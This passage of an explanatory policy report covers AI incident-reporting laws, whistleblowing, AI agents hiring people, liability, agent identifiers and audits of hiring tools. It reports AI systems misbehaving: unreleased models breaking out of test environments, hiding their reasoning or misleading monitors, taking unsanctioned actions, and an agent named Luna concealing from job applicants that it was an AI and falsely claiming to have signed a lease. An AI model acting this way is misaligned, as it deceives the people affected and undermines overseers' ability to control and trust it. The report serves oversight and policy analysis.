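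| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | New office in the Department of Financial Services, in confidence | European AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
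| Verification | No independent check | No independent check, but the office can write further rules | AI Office can ask for detailed documents |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | No provision | Lists non-retaliation as a sign of a healthy risk culture |

New York's and California's deadlines apply to the same short list of incidents, although New York's looks much stricter. The list covers theft or loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

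The Hugging Face break-in caused no reported deaths or injuries. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thought it would not qualify as a reportable incident under either law, or under a similar one in Illinois. A lawyer might argue that the clause on deception applies, but the company would be the first to decide whether it does. The European list includes cyberattacks whether or not anyone is hurt, so the company might have had to report the same event within five days if the AI Act covered the models involved. For incidents like this one, which events count as reportable matters more than the deadline.

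The quarterly summaries have a similar weakness. Mythos Preview was used internally for at least six weeks before its announcement, and a six-week period has a slightly less than even chance of including a quarterly deadline. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that developers write a report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, in a single format that would satisfy all three sets of rules.

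Transformer reports that a single AI Science Advisor reviews the summaries in California. The law does not specify how detailed they must be, and the state does not receive the test results behind them. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit, told Transformer that there is "no way to know from the outside" what companies have written.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its own published safety framework. To prove a statement false, the attorney general would need evidence, most of which is inside the company.

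An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made the reports on internal use public, but companies opposed this, according to Transformer. Another draft required annual third-party audits, according to a California Assembly analysis. The enacted law includes neither requirement, and it exempts the summaries and incident reports from public records requests. From January 2027, California will publish an annual report on incidents with the companies' names removed. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but auditors will only have to check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good.

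### How the public found out in 2026

The public first heard of Mythos by accident in late March 2026, when Fortune reported that the model existed after draft Anthropic posts turned up in an unsecured public data store. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Outsiders learned about Model 2 from Anthropic's own risk report, and about the GitHub and Hugging Face incidents from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a break-out from a test environment within about a week of OpenAI's, and that both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards. Meta reported similar behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

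The companies deserve some credit for what they chose to disclose. According to Transformer, the law did not require OpenAI to do anything about the model that posted its results on GitHub. The company still logged the misbehaviour, withdrew the model and improved its safeguards before letting staff use it again. Anthropic admitted in its report that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in its models.

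Voluntary disclosures are a poor basis for estimating how often incidents involving internal models occur. A company that reports five incidents may have had more than a company that reports none, or it may have looked harder and been more honest. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing how many models each company runs, how closely it monitors them and what it counts as an incident.

The same Axios article describes one source from outside the companies. The UK government's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cyber tests. It could do this because it had access to models for testing, which most outsiders don't have.

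In November, Axios published a much broader account, based on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models far more capable than the public ones. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some models in tests had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. The systems had sometimes been impossible to control. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

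Two dozen sources are much harder to dismiss than one, and the companies did not dispute the description in the replies that IBTimes UK reports. But worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article is better evidence that the incidents occurred than of what most staff think. Readers also can't use it to check how often a model misled its monitors, or under what conditions, because an auditor would need the test records for that.

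### Staff as a source of information

If a company's summaries are incomplete, an employee may be the only person who can tell the authorities. SB 53 therefore protects whistleblowers who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. They need only reasonable cause to believe the information is true.

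Employees can make protected reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in the same protected group who has the power to investigate. The company may not punish an employee for making such a report or use a contract to prevent one. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it.

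These protections are strong, but they cover a small group. An engineer who uses an unreleased model all day and notices that it hides its mistakes may not be "responsible" for managing risk, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. But a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law. SB 53 protects reports of that kind of danger only if they come from the covered group and connect the danger to a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An employee who knew about the GitHub posting might reasonably doubt that it qualified.

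SB 53 does not list journalists among the recipients of protected disclosures, so the people who spoke to Axios could not have relied on it. Anonymity was probably their main protection, as it was for the former naviHealth employees who described the 1 percent target. An employee who reports to a listed recipient has legal protection, but the public may hear nothing, because the law exempts the report from public records requests. The attorney general will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

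New York's amended law has no whistleblower section, so staff there depend on whatever protection other laws give them. The European code mentions non-retaliation as an example of a healthy risk culture, alongside others such as staff surveys, and leaves the EU's general whistleblower directive in place. The experts who led the drafting thought existing protections were inadequate and urged the AI Office to open its own channel for anonymous reports.

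Employees can also leave the company and speak openly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote on social media that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Fortune. A day earlier, Fortune (2026) had quoted another insider, Marks, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Statements like these can give outsiders a reason to investigate. But people who leave lose access to the company's systems, so what they know soon goes out of date.

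Kwon and Casper add that a whistleblower must first recognise a problem and understand that a regulator would care about it. This is harder if the model conceals its reasoning from staff too. Whistleblowers also report what has gone wrong and very little about normal operations, so a regulator that relies on them has no baseline for judging whether an incident was unusual.

### What the developers say

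The companies argue that internal use is a normal and necessary part of building a model safely. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory versions it does not intend to release, including Model 2. Weeks of private testing give staff time to find faults before a release exposes many people to them. Some of that testing requires versions without the usual safeguards, because testers cannot measure how much damage a model could do if it refuses every dangerous request. How much a developer should publish about such work is a separate question, and a detailed account of a model's hacking abilities could help an attacker.

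Anthropic's August report raised its estimate of the risk that a model will act against its developer's intentions in high-stakes situations, known as misalignment, from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. After finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks in Astra, a model it had not yet released, OpenAI slowed the release and introduced new safety practices.

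By November the companies sounded more cautious. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security.

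Anthropic's statement removes the simplest argument for leaving internal use alone, that a model can't hurt people outside the company if they can't buy it. The Hugging Face break-in had already made that argument hard to defend. Staff at both companies have also been debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and the statement bears on that proposal too. Keeping a model internal would protect the public from misuse by customers, and it might be the right choice for a model that the company cannot yet control. But the company's staff would still use the model, and the customers, academics and journalists who find faults in released models could not try it.

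## What changes when an AI agent hires the people who act for it?

Unlike an engineer who uses an unreleased model at work, a worker hired by an AI agent may not know they are dealing with a model, because the job posting looks much like any other.

The official at the benefits agency could have opened the medical report and disagreed with the software, but a worker hired by an AI agent carries out a task the agent has set. A worker sent to collect a parcel can check that it is there, but usually can't tell why the client wants it or what other workers are doing for the same client. An auditor can also learn less from the worker, who has an account name, a message and perhaps a receipt. The agency had a case file, even if the tool's output was missing from it.

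### Ninety-nine postings with the label "human"

RentAHuman.ai, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post paid tasks that people can apply to do. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 postings that were public on 20 February, which covered about two weeks. They found that 99 (32.7 percent) came from software connected directly to the site, not from someone filling in a browser form, but that the site labelled all 99 as the work of a "human".

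Mehta and Deshkumar inferred each posting's channel from an identification code in its public record. In 204 postings the code began with "user", meaning the client had logged in through a browser. In 52 it began with "apikey", meaning a program had connected using a key from the site. In the other 47 it began with "agent", meaning the posting came through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. Each route has its own login procedure, so they concluded that the site's server assigns these prefixes and clients can't choose them.

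A prefix shows how a job was posted, but not whether a person or an AI thought of it. A person can write a short script that posts jobs with a key, or approve every message that an AI model sends through the protocol. The study also found that one account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, and that some postings asked for results at an address on the client's own computer, where only a program could receive them. These are signs of automation, but an ordinary script would leave the same signs as an AI agent. Agents can also be miscounted as people, because an agent that operates a browser gets a "user" code. The study therefore gives 32.7 percent as a lower bound. That holds for automated posting, but the share that came from autonomous AI could be higher or lower.

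The "human" label appeared on 300 of the 303 postings, so workers could learn nothing from it. According to Mehta and Deshkumar, the site applied it by default to postings from programs, so an agent's owner could have left it there without meaning to deceive anyone. In that case these clients had a low profile, but nobody was keeping them secret. The paper also describes one account that used a key and had the label "other", so the true count may be slightly below 99.

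On 13 February, an account called "Clawdia" asked for someone to bring a cold soft drink to a man outside a members' club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Mehta and Deshkumar present this as an agent sending a person on an errand with no apparent human review. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) quotes more of the posting, which begins "My human David needs someone to meet him today". A worker who read that would have known the client was an AI agent, or was pretending to be one, whatever the label said. But David may have dictated the whole request as a stunt, and only a record of his instructions could show whether he did.

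The study covers an unusual two weeks. Clients posted 57 percent of the jobs in the first five days. Programs posted about 39 percent of those jobs, but their share then fell to 24 percent. Of the 37 postings marked "completed", 35 recorded no hired worker. The data therefore show what clients asked for but provide very little evidence of how many errands people ran.

### How much of Andon Market does the AI run?

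Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that sells books, candles and games, provides better evidence of how an agent and its hired staff work together. The startup Andon Labs opened it in April 2026 and put Luna, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge with a $100,000 budget. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the startup's shops and cafés as having zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026).

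Luna advertised for staff and held about 20 video interviews with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It didn't mention AI in the advertisement because doing so would "likely deter good applicants", as RetailWire quotes it. When one applicant said he couldn't see a face, Luna replied that it was an AI and had none. SFist reports that Luna did not tell its two hires up front that their only boss would be an AI agent. Luna had a reason for the omission, which makes it closer to secrecy than to a low profile, even if nobody at Andon Labs had asked for it.

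Blooloop quotes Andon Labs as saying that the shop had staff "because Luna knew that she needed them". But *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, NBC News Clone's reworked copy of an NBC News report, says that people at the startup had made hiring a priority before the launch. They also opened the bank account and approve significant purchases. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna described approvals by staff and sign-off by a "board".

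| Step | Luna's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Wrongly claimed to have signed the lease | Signed the lease and helped with permits |
| Money | Chose the stock and prices | Opened the account; approve significant purchases |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and chose two people | Made hiring a priority; became the legal employer |
| Dismissal | Proposed a warning, then recommended dismissal | Raised the matter, supplied facts, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |

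The false claim about the lease, from PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, is a good reason not to rely on an agent's account of its own role. When someone asked the shop for logs that separated the AI's decisions from people's, the reply on the shop's website, in Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, was the agent's own description of what it controlled.

The dismissal took place in July and became public on 14 August, when Perrigo (2026) reported it for Time in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a handbook that allowed a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but lost track of it and kept excusing the lateness.

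Staff at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules. Luna found them and proposed a verbal warning. It saw no case for dismissal because there was "no prior formal step on file", according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*. Staff then told it that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. They also asked it to "think about if this is really the right fit", which Petersson admitted was a "leading" question, Mint reports, citing Time. Luna then recommended "parting ways", and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

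People therefore chose when to raise the matter, gave Luna the fact that changed its answer, and dismissed the employee. Public accounts often leave this out. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the dismissal to the AI. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, writes that Luna had issued repeated warnings, which conflicts with the logs Mint describes. An auditor who started with either account would overestimate Luna's role.

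The police departments and insurers described earlier had reasons to emphasise the human's role. A startup that wants to show what AI can do has the opposite incentive. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Labs' shop except to market the company. A decision record corrects both kinds of exaggeration. Andon Labs deserves credit for sharing its logs with Time, which is the only reason the public knows about the leading question.

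An auditor can also rerun an agent's decision, which is impossible with a human manager. If Andon Labs kept the exact model version and Luna's full input, an auditor could replay the conversation 100 times with the leading question and 100 times without it. If Luna recommended dismissal in 90 of the replays with the question and 15 of those without it, the question would explain most of the result. News Anyway reports that Andon Labs replayed the case on seven frontier models. That shows how other models would handle the employee, but an auditor would have to vary the staff's messages to measure how much of the decision came from the staff.

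### Who is responsible for the wrong tree?

It is fairly easy to find someone responsible for what happens at Andon Market. Andon Labs legally employs the workers, owns the shop through a subsidiary called Vendings and Stuff, and has said it will step in when needed. When an agent hires a stranger for an afternoon, no company fills any of these roles.

In another invented case, a landlord's company runs an AI agent to manage its rental houses. The landlord tells the agent to have the overgrown front garden at number 14 cleared for less than £200. The agent hires a gardener through a website but puts number 41 in the instructions, and the gardener cuts down a stranger's pear tree.

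Krook examines cases of this kind mainly under English criminal law, where most serious crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. Under an old rule, a person who is used to commit a crime without knowing it is an "innocent agent", and whoever used them is guilty as if he had committed the act himself. Krook's example is *Saunders & Archer*, in which a man gave a poisoned apple to his wife, who passed it to their child without knowing it was poisoned. The court convicted the husband of murder, and the wife was innocent.

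In the pear tree case, the guilt cannot pass to anyone. The gardener believed that the client owned the tree, and the landlord asked for something lawful and did not foresee the mistake. The agent is not a legal person, and its developer did not intend the harm. Krook calls this a *responsibility gap*, a term that Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm caused by machines whose behaviour nobody could predict. The gardener would lose his protection if he knew that the client did not own the tree, and possibly if he suspected it and deliberately avoided asking.

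Krook considers whether each of four parties (the user, the agent, the developer and the worker) would be liable in five scenarios. Of the 20 outcomes, Krook finds a party clearly liable in one, possibly liable in ten and not liable in nine. These counts overstate the gap in liability, because five of the outcomes concern the AI agent, which can't be liable in any scenario, and a victim needs only one responsible party in each case. But the criminal law does seem to have a gap in the scenario closest to the pear tree, in which an agent goes beyond lawful instructions. Krook finds nobody liable there unless the worker knew about the crime.

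Civil law leaves a smaller gap. An honest mistake is no defence to trespass in England. In *Basely v Clarkson* (1681), a man was held liable for mowing his neighbour's grass even though he believed it was his own. The tree's owner could therefore sue the gardener, even though the gardener knew less about the job than anyone else and may have earned £150 from it. The landlord's company might have to pay as well. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline liable for the chatbot's wrong advice. An English court could likewise treat the agent's message as the company's own, although a Canadian small-claims decision does not bind it.

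Krook proposes *strict liability*, which requires no proof of fault, for users whose agents cause harm of a commonly known kind. One model is the Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a tiger must pay for the damage it does however careful he was, while the keeper of a dog generally pays only if he knew that the dog had a dangerous trait. If the law treated agents like dogs, a landlord whose agent had never before confused two addresses would not be liable when it did. Parliament could avoid that by treating every agent that can hire people like a tiger, but this would discourage many harmless uses.

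Krook would also apply strict liability to workers for commonly known risks. This is hard to defend while websites label AI clients as human, because workers can't take precautions against an AI they don't know about. Krook warns that if the police can't trace the user, they may have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible as the only person they can identify. For developers, Krook borrows an Australian doctrine that infers a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. Under this doctrine, a developer that released an agent without proper testing could count as reckless even if no employee foresaw the harm.

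Some scholars would hold the agent itself responsible. Krook replies that there is no practical way to punish it. If the authorities ban one copy, its user can start another, and if they ban the underlying model, they penalise every other customer. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, whom Krook cites, suggest grouping a person's agents into an "algorithmic corporation" that can make contracts, own money and pay fines. Krook accepts that this would help tie many agents to one owner, but still wants the user to be directly liable.

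Prevention might be easier than any of these. Krook doubts that people can supervise agents that take hundreds of small steps, which is a fair objection to approving every email, but agents hire people much less often. Mehta and Deshkumar propose that websites require a person's approval for postings above a set level of risk. A landlord who had to confirm "cut down the vegetation at number 41" would have had a good chance of noticing the error, though someone who approves many such requests may stop reading them.

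### From the gardener to an account

Liability helps the tree's owner only if she can find the landlord. She starts with the gardener, whom a neighbour saw at work. He shows her the posting, which is labelled "human" and gives a display name. The label may be false, and the name may be temporary. One account in the RentAHuman data posted under "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor".

The website's operator has information the gardener lacks, because its server recorded which account posted the job, by which route, and how the client paid. Mehta and Deshkumar want sites to show workers the route, which should take almost no effort if the server already assigns a prefix. This would warn the gardener about most automated clients, but not about an agent that uses a browser. The operator could also give the client's details to the tree's owner, but it may require a court order first, and the owner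 may still be unable to trace a client who gave a false name and paid in cryptocurrency.

### Agent identifiers

*Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, examines identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring as ways to make an agent's activity easier to trace. An *agent identifier* is a label attached to an agent's actions that shows which system acted and who is responsible for it. If the gardening job had carried one, the website could have looked it up to find the landlord's company.

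The identifier must distinguish between customers as well as models. Thousands of people may run agents on the same version of Claude, so the model's name would identify its developer but not the landlord. If the company runs ten copies of its agent under one identifier, the identifier shows which company ran the agent but not which copy confused the addresses. A stranger could also put the same identifier on another agent, which would then be traced to the wrong company.

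A digital signature would stop the simplest forgeries. The agent would sign each posting with a secret key, and the website would check the signature against a published list. But anyone who copied the agent together with its key could sign as well. A safer design keeps the main key with a separate service, which gives the agent a pass that expires after, say, an hour. A stolen pass would then work only briefly, and the service could cut off the account.

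Krook objects to identifiers because an agent that loses one can come back with another. This is a good objection to punishing agents through their identifiers, but a weaker one to using identifiers to find people. If the issuer has checked the landlord's identity, ten new identifiers will all lead to the same landlord. Krook also describes a scheme that ties every action by an agent to a human with a unique identity.

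All of this depends on websites refusing agents that have no identifier. Even if they do, an owner who wanted to stay hidden could have the agent pose as a person in a browser. The site could prevent this by checking every client's identity, but people who only want help with a wardrobe would lose some privacy.

### Activity logs and monitoring

Once the tree's owner has found the company, she still needs to know what went wrong. An *activity log* records an agent's inputs and outputs. It would show whether the landlord typed 41 or the agent changed the number, and therefore whether the landlord is right to blame the software. The website's records can't show this because they begin with the agent's posting.

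The landlord holds the log and may have a reason to delete it. If another company hosts the agent, that company may have its own copy, but a landlord who runs an openly available model on his own computer may have the only one. Chan and colleagues discuss this problem and suggest that companies that rent out computing power or provide the tools agents use, which would include hiring websites, could help oversee such agents.

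The website could make tampering with the log easier to detect without reading it. Whenever the agent posted a job, it would also send the site a *hash*, a short string of characters calculated from the log up to that point. Changing even one digit of the log later would produce a different hash. The site would learn nothing about the landlord's tenants or finances, but a court could check that the log he handed over was the one that existed when the gardener got the job. The hash could not prove that the log was complete or truthful to begin with.

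Monitoring happens while the agent works, so it can prevent harm as well as explain it. A system at Andon Labs continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its standing instructions and alerts staff if Luna breaks a rule. A similar check could have compared the address in the gardener's instructions with the company's list of houses and stopped the job. But monitoring catches only what its designers thought to look for. Luna wrote the handbook that set the attendance rules at Andon Market, so comparing its behaviour with its original instructions might not have revealed that it had forgotten those rules.

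Logs and monitoring also expose other people. The landlord's log may contain tenants' complaints and bank details, and the website's records show where the gardener was on a particular afternoon. Chan and colleagues warn that visibility could reduce privacy and give power to the few companies that collect the data. Keeping detailed logs only for consequential actions, such as hiring someone, would reduce both risks.

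### Capital and insurance

Money set aside could pay for the tree even if the landlord's company had nothing left. The law might require anyone whose agent can hire people to register a minimum amount of capital. Suppose the company registers £5,000. That covers many gardening errors, but if it runs 50 copies of the agent against the same deposit, there is only £100 for each. The law would have to tie the amount to what the agents do in total, which requires knowing how many there are.

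Compulsory insurance would spread the cost more widely, as it does for cars. Insurers would also do some of an auditor's work, because they would have a commercial reason to ask for logs and charge more for careless agents. But insurers usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and an owner who hides an agent from the authorities probably won't insure it.

In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, funded by a levy on insurers, compensates victims of uninsured or untraceable drivers. A similar fund for AI agents could pay the tree's owner before anyone had identified the landlord. The tree's owner would still have to show that an AI agent had sent the gardener, which the false label makes difficult. Careful owners of AI agents would also pay for those who avoided the scheme.

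### Who owns the company?

The identifier leads to a company, which may have other people behind it besides the landlord. Anyone can trace Andon Market to Vendings and Stuff and then to Andon Labs because Andon Labs wants publicity. An owner who doesn't want attention can put the agent in a *shell company*, which has no real business, and own that company through another one abroad.

Registers of company ownership are meant to show who is behind such chains. British companies must name the people who hold more than 25 percent of their shares or votes, or who otherwise control them, and anyone can search the register. If five siblings each own 20 percent of the landlord's company and none of them controls it in another way, the register won't list any of them as owners. A company can also register a *nominee*, someone who holds the shares on another person's behalf, although this breaks the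 rules if it conceals the person in control. Britain began requiring directors and owners to verify their identities in November 2025, which makes it harder to register invented people but does little to stop real people from lending their names.

Access is narrower elsewhere. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in November 2022 that giving the general public access to ownership registers interfered too much with owners' privacy. Journalists and others with a legitimate interest can still apply for access. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to a federal database. If the landlord's company were in Delaware, the tree's owner would probably have to sue the company and use discovery to learn who was behind it.

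She could not tell from even an accurate ownership register who had instructed the agent. The owner may have left the running of the houses to a manager, who may have left it to the agent. A register of AI systems could at least record that the company used an agent for this work, but not who gave the agent a particular task.

### Algorithm codes in trade reports

European securities law already requires investment firms to record whether a person or an algorithm made a trading decision. Under Article 26 of the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR), an investment firm that carries out a trade must report it to its national regulator by the end of the next working day. The report identifies the client, the person or computer algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision, and the one responsible for executing the trade. A client that is a company or other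 legal entity needs an internationally recognised identification code before the firm can trade for it.

A technical standard from 2017 explains how to identify an algorithm. The firm gives each set of code or trading strategy its own designation, uses it consistently and never gives it to another algorithm. A regulator that notices strange trades can therefore pick out all those that came from the same algorithm at the same firm, and ask the firm about it. The public sees none of this, so the firm does not have to reveal its strategy to competitors. A hiring website could keep a similar record for each job:

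| | EU trade report | Record of the gardening job |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The buyer's or seller's identification code | The landlord's company and its registration number |
| Who decided | Code for a person or algorithm in the investment firm | Code for the landlord or the agent, with its version |
| Who carried it out | Code for a person or algorithm in the investment firm | The gardener's account |
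| Who holds the record | The firm and the national regulator | The website, which would release it on a court's order |

A website that charges a small fee on a £150 job can't afford to do everything a bank does. But it already has most of this information, and it wouldn't have to report anything until somebody complained.

A word-for-word copy of the European rule would not cover the landlord's agent, because the rule covers only algorithms *within the investment firm*. If a customer's own AI agent chooses some shares and sends the order to a broker, the report names the customer as the client and does not have to identify the agent. The hiring website is in the broker's position and the landlord is its customer. To identify the agent, the website would have to ask the landlord which algorithm it used, as well as reporting its own, and rely on the landlord to answer honestly. An investment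 firm can be fined or lose its licence for filing false reports, but the landlord's company has no licence.

Shared decisions are harder to record. When a person and an algorithm both help execute a trade, the European standard requires the firm to name whichever was primarily responsible, using criteria the firm set beforehand. This keeps reports simple and is probably enough to find the right desk at a bank. Under the same rule, Andon Labs would have had to attribute the dismissal to either Luna or the employee who asked the leading question. Either choice would have omitted the other's part, so a record of hired work should be able to name both.

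## Do registers and disclosure duties bring hidden systems into view?

In the pear tree case, the hiring website's record would help only after the damage was done and somebody had complained. A *register* is an official list in which developers or deployers must enter the AI systems they supply or use, and it could help much earlier. If a public register had listed the benefits agency's tool, the disability charity could have found the tool in an afternoon, before studying the officials' training and caseloads.

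Registers differ in who has to make the entries. A vendor knows how its product works, while an employer or agency knows what it uses the product for. Registers also differ in whether everyone can read them or only officials, and in whether leaving a system out can lead to a fine.

These registers all list only what somebody declares. Car registration also relies on owners declaring their cars, but every car on the road must show a number plate, so a police officer can spot one that doesn't. Nobody can spot an unregistered hiring tool this way, because applicants get the same rejection email whether the employer registered its tool, failed to register it or has no tool.

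Some disclosure laws require each organisation to publish information on its own website rather than in a central list. One example is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software used in hiring and promotion. It took effect in July 2023, and two groups of researchers and a state auditor have since tried to measure how well it works.

### Which tools the New York law covers

The law applies to tools based on machine learning, statistics or similar methods that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other evidence.

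Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 40 percent of the weight and two interviewers' ratings 30 percent each. The law applies, because the score counts for more than either rating. If the employer cuts the score to 30 percent and gives one interviewer 40, the law probably no longer applies, although the software is the same. Applicants can't see the weights, and an employer that never wrote any down can describe its process however suits it.

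Under Local Law 144, an employer with a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's *impact ratio* is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Employers must report the ratios, but the law does not forbid low ones.

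### What a missing notice means

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for these audits and notices as a job applicant would, for the study *Null Compliance*. The students spent up to half an hour searching the website of each of 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. The researchers then checked the students' findings and got two more audit reports by emailing the employers. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

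The study can't show that the roughly 95 percent of employers without an audit report were breaking the law, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 used a covered tool. If only 30 did, the 18 audit reports would mean that 60 percent of those employers had published one. If 300 did, the figure would be 6 percent.

Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*. An employer without a notice might have no such tool, or might have one and believe the law does not cover it. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have emailed the notice to applicants, as the law allows, in which case the students could not see it because they did not apply. Or it might have paid for an audit and decided not to publish it. The employers' websites do not show which of them are breaking the law.

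Asking the employers did not help much. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and the researchers could not check this. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. If that is true, the law changed the company's behaviour in a way that a count of notices would not show.

A longer search found more audits but ran into the same difficulty. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching between July 2023 and November 2024, and collected 44 reports covering 116 audits of particular tools and positions. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, and cite an industry estimate that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. The share that ought to have published an audit lies between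 the two figures, because much of that software only stores and sorts applications, and some of the companies may hire few people in New York.

Published audits can also disappear. Employers and auditors often posted the new year's report at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier report. Gerchick and colleagues dropped one report from their data because it vanished before they had saved a proper copy. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have skipped the yearly audit or stopped using the tool. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the law does not require employers to say when they stop.

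### Why employers might publish only good results

An employer that publishes a low impact ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to keep the audit private and risk a fine. The city can charge $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation could cost up to $547,500 over a year. That is more than the $365,000 that iTutorGroup paid in 2023 to settle the first American case about algorithmic bias in hiring. But if an employer puts its chance of getting caught at 1 in 100, its expected cost from even the maximum fine is only $5,475.

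Evidence suggests that some employers hold back bad results. In the 13 distinct reports Wright and colleagues analysed, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed low ratios for two groups. It did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

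Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. This looks less favourable than the earlier study's finding but is compatible with it, because an audit contains many ratios. The reports in the earlier study had about 30 each. If 2.3 percent of ratios are low and they fall at random, about half of all audits with 30 ratios will contain at least one. Employers evidently publish some unfavourable figures, so any filtering is incomplete, but neither study can measure it without the unpublished audits.

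Even a published audit may reveal little about the employer that posted it. The rules let employers pool their data, so a company can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Some auditors used artificial data, in one case scores from a random number generator. The race or sex of some applicants was missing from 83 percent of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all those applicants belonged to a single group, 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8, though they think this unlikely. If those applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28 percent.

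### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how New York City had enforced the law up to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper.

Both numbers cover only companies that had already published audits. The department took the 32 names from lists of such employers made by Cornell researchers and the ACLU, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, one of the firms that carry out these audits. The comparison is strong evidence that the department read the audits carelessly, but it doesn't cover employers that published none. It also can't be used to count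 how many of the 32 broke the law, because one company can have several problems and the Comptroller called the violations only potential.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer. Fixing the helpline would help, but applicants who don't know that a tool scored them would still have no reason to call.

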